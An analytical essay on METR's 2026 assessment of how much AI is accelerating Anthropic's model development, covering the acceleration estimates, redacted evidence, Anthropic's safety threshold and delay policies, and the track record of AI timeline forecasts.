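Public data can't show how much AI is speeding up research, because most of the evidence is in AI companies' private records. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its records. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

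### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

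The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, and choices in the analysis matter at least as much. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

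METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to less clearly defined work.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than the baseline, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world impact.

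METR is confident that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so something else must account for the acceleration. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that software used to improve threefold each year while training compute grew fivefold. With compute still growing fivefold, software would have to improve 34-fold a year to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, which makes a doubling surprising. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would require about a sevenfold improvement each year, and its upper figure of 3 would require nearly 700-fold. A sevenfold rate would take only a substantial improvement in research, but a 700-fold rate would be extraordinary. This is a reason to suspect that a slow baseline or the choice of benchmarks explains some of the measured acceleration.

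### Why unreleased models change the picture

METR's data included three unreleased models that were better than any public model at the time. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access.

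Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. These newer models make it less plausible that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace.

If a single jump explained the whole speedup, the estimate should eventually fall as more data came in. For example, if the jump was worth eight months of ordinary progress and the old pace then resumed, average progress over the new period would be 2.0 times the old pace after eight months, 1.7 times after twelve months and 1.3 times after two years. The estimate instead rose from 1.7 to 1.9, though that rise is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Three models in about three months are also a short record, and they may share a recent improvement that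 won't be repeated.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If the causes multiply rather than add, the result is 1.9^0.8, also about 1.7.

| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
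|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

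METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. None of this shows the estimate is wrong, but independent access to the same records would be very useful.

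Anthropic staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The argument is convincing for a single breakthrough or batch of data, but weaker for hiring, because a company that keeps expanding its staff faster than before can sustain faster progress for some time.

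Staff polls suggest a much larger effect, but METR considers them very weak evidence. In informal votes on Slack, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People put little effort into such votes, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In its May 2026 review, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

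The polls conflict less with METR's estimate than they seem to. With the weights used earlier to convert labour uplift into faster progress, a true uplift of 12 would make capability improve only about 2.2 times as fast. Improvement 1.7 times as fast would require an uplift of about 6. In July Kwa concluded that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, which is compatible with 6 but doesn't confirm it.

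### Help with research, and research that AI leads

The acceleration so far comes mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI already does much of the routine work. Benzinga (2026) reports that, by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems.

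Anthropic tracks this change with its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026. According to the index, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who leads the work, not how much the work improves the models, so Claude's share of the progress may differ from 26%.

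Two points on the index can support very different forecasts. If Claude's share started at 1% and follows the S-shaped curve of the composition effect, it would pass 50% around October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. If it rises in a straight line, it would reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The remaining tasks may be harder to hand over, which would make all these dates too early.

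METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress over the next twelve months. If that is right, the need to run experiments, which could weaken the self-improvement loop, isn't yet a serious obstacle at Anthropic. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

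### Anthropic's threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) stated that AI had significantly sped up progress but had not doubled its pace. A private version, which METR also read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had become 1.97 times as fast.

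The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the threshold.

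| Source | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | less than 2 |
| Private risk report, August | 1.97 on one indicator, as calculated by METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 on the AECI, about 2 overall |

Some of these figures describe how much faster Anthropic is progressing than it used to, while the public risk report compares its research with what the company could do without AI. On METR's central figures, progress is roughly twice as fast as it was, but AI has made it only about 1.7 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on whether the threshold counts the whole acceleration or only AI's part. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

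Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company reached this decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading. The announcement is partly a forecast, so it adds little independent support to METR's measurements.

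Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

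### A deliberate delay in the loop

On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he thinks AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may soon be able to. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

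Such a rule would directly lengthen the generation time. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the six-week generation time by a third, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it about two and a half to three times as long. The real slowdown would be smaller, because training runs overlap and researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. But singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and a minimum wait would prevent that.

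Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the postponement. The delay will make the company's growth rate harder to interpret, because slower progress in early 2027 could reflect the delay rather than a weakening loop. The pause in releases will make public models an even poorer guide to what Anthropic has built.

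### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

METR assessed only Anthropic, so the evidence about Anthropic's rivals comes mostly from their own statements. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents' success rates on real research tasks suggest that AI's contribution is growing but that people still do much of the work.

In November OpenAI also published data on the perplexity of its models after pre-training, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity can keep falling after a model reaches full marks on a benchmark, so it is useful for comparing models over many years. But it would miss much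 of the progress from reinforcement learning or better software around the model, and companies would have to test their models on the same text to compare results.

Google has offered less evidence. According to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Frequent releases aren't evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

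Public scores suggest that Anthropic may not be the only company to have sped up. Anthropic should have gained almost eleven months on a rival that hadn't accelerated, after a year at 1.9 times its old pace. But Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Anthropic may instead have started from behind or held back better models.

### A change of mix, feedback or a single step

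A one-time jump could explain part of what happened in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role. It explains the following year less well, because the newest models have raised the estimated growth rate rather than lowered it. A series of separate improvements could still produce a steep trend for a year, and there are too few models to rule that out.

A changing mix of human and AI work fits the rapid rise in the share of research that Claude leads. It could also explain the acceleration while AI mostly assists people. People can ignore AI when it doesn't help, so their output starts at its old level and AI adds a small but fast-growing amount. As at OpenAI, part of that growth may come from wider adoption of agents and from chips moving to them, neither of which can continue for long.

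Anthropic's models also help to build better ones, which is a simple form of feedback. The evidence doesn't show that this loop can sustain itself. In the model from the previous section, a loop with a strength of 0.4 would eventually make progress about 1.7 times as fast, with no further acceleration. Applying the 80% share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives strengths from about 0.2 to 0.6, all well below the threshold of 1.

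Those strengths are correct only if AI's help has already had its full effect. If it hasn't, the loop could be stronger, and the pace could still rise far above 1.7. A feedback loop that started after a one-off improvement is probably the best explanation of Anthropic's record, but a composition effect could produce much the same curve over a single year. Readers could tell the two apart only if Anthropic published how fast AI's own contribution is growing and whether that contribution's doubling time is shrinking.

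## Have forecasts based on past trends been too low?

Forecasts of fast growth can be too low because people underestimate compounding. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people short series, such as a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. At that rate, the index would reach about 22,000 five years later. In some conditions, two-thirds of the subjects gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the answers, and people who dealt with growth processes every day did no better.

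People make similar mistakes in household finance. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), used a US survey that asked people how much they would repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Almost everyone gave too low a rate. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may call that 20%, but the true rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third ignored compounding completely. Someone who does this expects $100 invested at 10% a year to grow to $300 after 20 years, but it would grow to $673.

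During the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) found that Americans tended to see the spread of the virus as linear, and that correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing. In an experiment by Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020), most subjects drastically underestimated how many infections restrictions would prevent. They did better when growth was described in doubling times rather than growth rates. When asked how much time the restrictions would gain, the median subject answered correctly.

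This bias is a different error from fitting the right kind of curve to the wrong period. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that underestimation got worse when they added a constant to every number in a series. A constant is a slow part with a growth rate of zero. With 100 added, for example, the pollution index becomes 103, 107, 120, 155 and 248. Someone who correctly compounds the average growth over those years will still predict about 740 five years later, when the true value is about 22,100. AI forecasters draw their trends on logarithmic charts, so they seldom make the first mistake, but they can easily fit the curve to the wrong period.

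### Forecasts of AI have missed in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, and most of the AI forecasts it has collected have been too low. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. In 2026 the FRI concluded from results on coding benchmarks and time horizons that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

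Other forecasters have been too optimistic about coding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 88%. It rose to 81%, so forecasters expected nearly twice the gain that occurred. Some had reasoned that companies were training their models specifically for this benchmark. On Cybench, a test of hacking ability, the same forecasters' predictions were too low, by a wider margin.

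| Forecast | Expected | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (FRI tournament) | 2.3% or 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2025 (*AI 2027*'s accelerating curve) | 4 hours | 27 minutes | Too high |
| 50% time horizon in February 2026 (line from GPT-4 at the long-run rate) | 2 hours | about 12 hours | Too low |
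| AI's speed-up of progress in 2026 (Ryan Greenblatt) | 1.15 to 1.3 times | about 1.7 times, on METR's central figures | Too low, if METR is right |

Only the fourth row tests a plain extension of the past trend. Experts on a panel may give low numbers because they distrust the trend, so their misses are weak evidence about extrapolation. The long-run line was too low, as one would expect if it was fitted to a slower period. A line fitted to the years since 2024 has done much better, at least for public models, whose scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at a nearly steady rate up to September 2026.

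Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more elaborate trend forecast in 2020. Her report, described in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. It then extended trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when someone could afford that computation. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. It is too early to judge the forecast, but Cotra now expects transformative AI sooner.

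*AI 2027* has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind the scenario. The scenario was published that April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, or 83% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later put the pace at about 65%, and later still at about 75%. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman researcher in August 2027. If the pace from publication onward were 65% of that predicted, the date would move to November 2028. At 75%, it would move to May 2028.

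That would be roughly as expected, since *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as about an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and his colleagues' medians were later.

The overall grade also combines measures that differed widely. In the first grading, benchmark scores and data-centre construction were close to the scenario's pace and revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but the speed-up from AI's help with research was at only 17% of its predicted level. Revenue has since passed the scenario's figures, and METR's findings imply that the research speed-up has too. Part of the apparent rise in the research speed-up may be due to different evidence, because METR had access to internal Anthropic records that nobody had used for the first grading.

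Greenblatt's forecasts have also been both too high and too low. In early 2025 he saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress on easily checked programming tasks, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. In a post that month, he accepted that this jump had not happened and judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. At the time, he expected only a small speed-up from AI in 2026.

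Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast that was clearly too low. The forecast was that AI's time horizon would be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, the time horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Whether a forecast looks too low or too high can therefore depend on the tasks used to test it.

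On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system moved later, from 2031 at the start of 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. This doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong, since neither date has arrived. The question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so the forecast depends partly on robotics, where progress may have little to do with AI's help in writing code.

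Anthropic has made a bolder prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true. Only a few months before the deadline, Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successor without people.

### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project publishes its models, so outsiders can see which assumptions produce its dates. The version behind *AI 2027* forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost. One of its two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's 80% time horizon to a threshold, which one forecaster set at a month and a half and another at ten years. Both forecasters gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and 40% to an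 accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. The model then moved the dates even earlier to account for AI's help with research.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. He drew a different accelerating curve, also with three adjustable numbers, that fitted the data about as well. By 2030, the forecasters' curve reaches an infinite horizon, while his reaches a horizon of a few months. Because the data did not clearly favor either curve, the forecasters' choice depended on their beliefs about AI.

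His smaller complaints were that the model fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimates have wide error bars, and that its written description did not always match its code. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of these criticisms and promised changes.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team replied that it had never asked people to trust the model completely and that it used other evidence itself. Titotal had declined to offer his own model because he thought it would probably be very shaky too. The team's reply fairly describes how it used the model, but the curve was still inaccurate, since measured horizons were far below it by the end of 2025.

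The team's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), treats automation in stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running), and the intelligence explosion follows. The model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. If METR's estimate is right, this change made the assumption less accurate.

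The new model's forecast still depended heavily on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective training compute, the forecast date for the automation of coding moves to 2042.

### The November update

The team now focuses mainly on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected it in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

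The largest reason was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

| Method | Date of the SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
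| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate |
| Extension of uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Exponential extension of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports of their own productivity are accurate |
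| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | AI software can sustain runaway growth by itself |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | The model's structure is sound |

The December date for uplift per point assumes that staff reports of growing uplift are accurate, while the July date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. The July date is earlier because the whole speed-up would then have built up within a year, making the line steeper.

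The agreement among the six methods is limited evidence because most of them rely on Anthropic's records or on its employees' opinions of their own productivity. An error in either source would shift several dates in the same direction. Davidson's model assumes the runaway growth that is in dispute. The first method doesn't assume any feedback, only that a pace measured over about one year will continue for another year.

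That pace is uncertain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, gives the slopes behind METR's estimate. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. If a milestone lies 30 points above Anthropic's best model of October 2026, the company would reach it in a little over 12 months at 29 points a year. If the true acceleration is 1.1 times, the bottom of the range METR found under other assumptions, it would take 22 months, and at 2.9 times it would take about eight. The number of points to a superhuman researcher is also unknown.

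The filtered model gives the earliest date. The team ran its existing model with many combinations of settings and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs of the most aggressive version would have reached that speed-up. The runs it kept tend to have AI research taste that is already high, about equal to the median human researcher's, so further rapid progress follows almost automatically. When the team also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later because the runs that met both conditions had a slower rate of growth.

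Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if its structure is right and only its settings are uncertain. But the remaining runs come from a model that had just missed badly, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason without reaching a strong conclusion. They acknowledged that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main result.

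All the 2027 dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic has already postponed its next pre-training run and delayed using new models to help build others. The authors want a pause, and nobody has defined how long a delay must be to count as substantial. If there is no superhuman researcher by the start of 2028, people could disagree about whether the reason was caution or a bad forecast.

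### Other revisions and the sceptics' replies

Paul Christiano, long known for expecting a slow takeoff and now an OpenAI board member, revised his views in the same weeks. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He cited AI's recent performance on research tasks in computer science and mathematics, as well as METR's findings. He called the benchmark data very noisy and was relying partly on METR's assurance that the private records show the same thing. He also said that the most obvious error in his past predictions was that AI had progressed much faster than he expected, and that this was already clear a year earlier.

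Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, was more sceptical at first. His June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", described the inability to keep learning on the job as a huge bottleneck. In November 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defended his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030, but he hasn't abandoned the earlier argument. When a reader objected that he saw nothing like this from AI in his own job, Patel agreed that missing learning abilities hold today's models back, and said it was naive to expect them to automate all white-collar work as they are.

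These revisions are not independent. Three or four well-informed people who change their minds after the same redacted report provide little more evidence than one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field as a small world in which Cotra, for example, is married to Christiano. Cotra said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for far more and better concrete evidence. A sceptic quoted in the article thought METR's report "is missing too much".

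The most detailed reply comes from Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas many sceptics doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from fields where it isn't readily available to AI. METR's report has no bearing on that step, so it gives these sceptics no reason to change their minds.

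Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. He has no figures for this, but infers it because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, twice the usual amount of experiment compute speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. On METR's central estimate of 1.9, that would leave a factor of about 1.5 for AI's help and everything else. On METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would leave almost nothing.

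His third argument concerns labour uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up researchers. His earlier analysis showed that researchers working seven times as fast could account for most of the acceleration. He now thinks a speedup that large is not credible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. That percentage fits a rule in which doubling everyone's speed is equivalent to quadrupling the headcount, so a sevenfold speedup is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI. By the same rule, that is an uplift of only 1.3.

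The two figures aren't quite comparable. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, so their answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But people answer the question by saying what they would give up, which is harder to exaggerate than a multiple. Tadepalli thinks an uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, and that the true effect is somewhat larger.

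He also points to Google DeepMind, which has recently caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks even though its published results on research automation are very different from METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help were now decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. However, Anthropic and OpenAI may still be well ahead in private.

Naam argues that *AI 2027* and METR's trend overstate what AI can do in real work. He draws on records from OpenAI and Google, and uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's. The forecasters who moved their dates forward relied on evidence from Anthropic, so they and Naam could both be right about the companies they studied.

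### How far one report should move a forecast

METR's estimate is noisy, so a forecaster who trusted an earlier model should have revised their forecast only part of the way towards it. Suppose the forecaster's best guess for AI's speed-up in November was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR's figures imply a range of about 1.24 to 2.6 for AI's own contribution. If we treat that as an 80% interval around 1.7 and combine it with the earlier guess by Bayes' rule, the new best guess is about 1.4. Selecting only simulations that match 1.7 leaves out this adjustment. The bottom of METR's range, 1.24, also falls within what Greenblatt expected for 2026.

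On the other hand, the surprise is evidence that the earlier model was wrong. Suppose the forecaster had seen a 20% chance that the model was badly mistaken, and a 30% chance of a 1.7 speed-up if it was. If the speed-up really is 1.7, the chance that the model is badly mistaken rises to about 65%, so a large revision is reasonable. The size of the revision should depend mostly on how reliable the 1.7 figure is, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

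Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many of the revisions were overdue, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing faster research for months. For someone who had ignored those statements, a big revision in November may correct that mistake as well as respond to METR. That could justify the size of the revision, but it doesn't make METR's number more precise.

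### Selective memory

Tadepalli calls the recent revisions suspiciously asymmetric. Ignoring evidence on one side can greatly bias a forecast even if each revision is sensible. For example, a forecaster might get one piece of news each quarter, equally likely to justify moving a date six months earlier or six months later. If she responds only to news that favours an earlier date, her forecast will move earlier by an average of three months a quarter, or a full year annually, even though the news justifies no change on average.

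Some forecasters have moved their predictions later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the automation of coding by several years and published low grades for its own scenario. Greenblatt also lengthened his timelines after progress in 2025 was slower than it might have been. In August 2026, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected the full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031.

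People remember the forecasting record as more one-sided than it is. The commentary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* says that AI is moving "much faster than anyone predicted". But *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the things its authors later graded, and its accelerating curve overshot the 80% time horizon about ninefold. Sceptics can be just as selective if they remember that curve and forget the mathematical Olympiad. Forecasts are much harder to misremember when people collect them before the outcome and score them all, as Epoch AI did for 2025.
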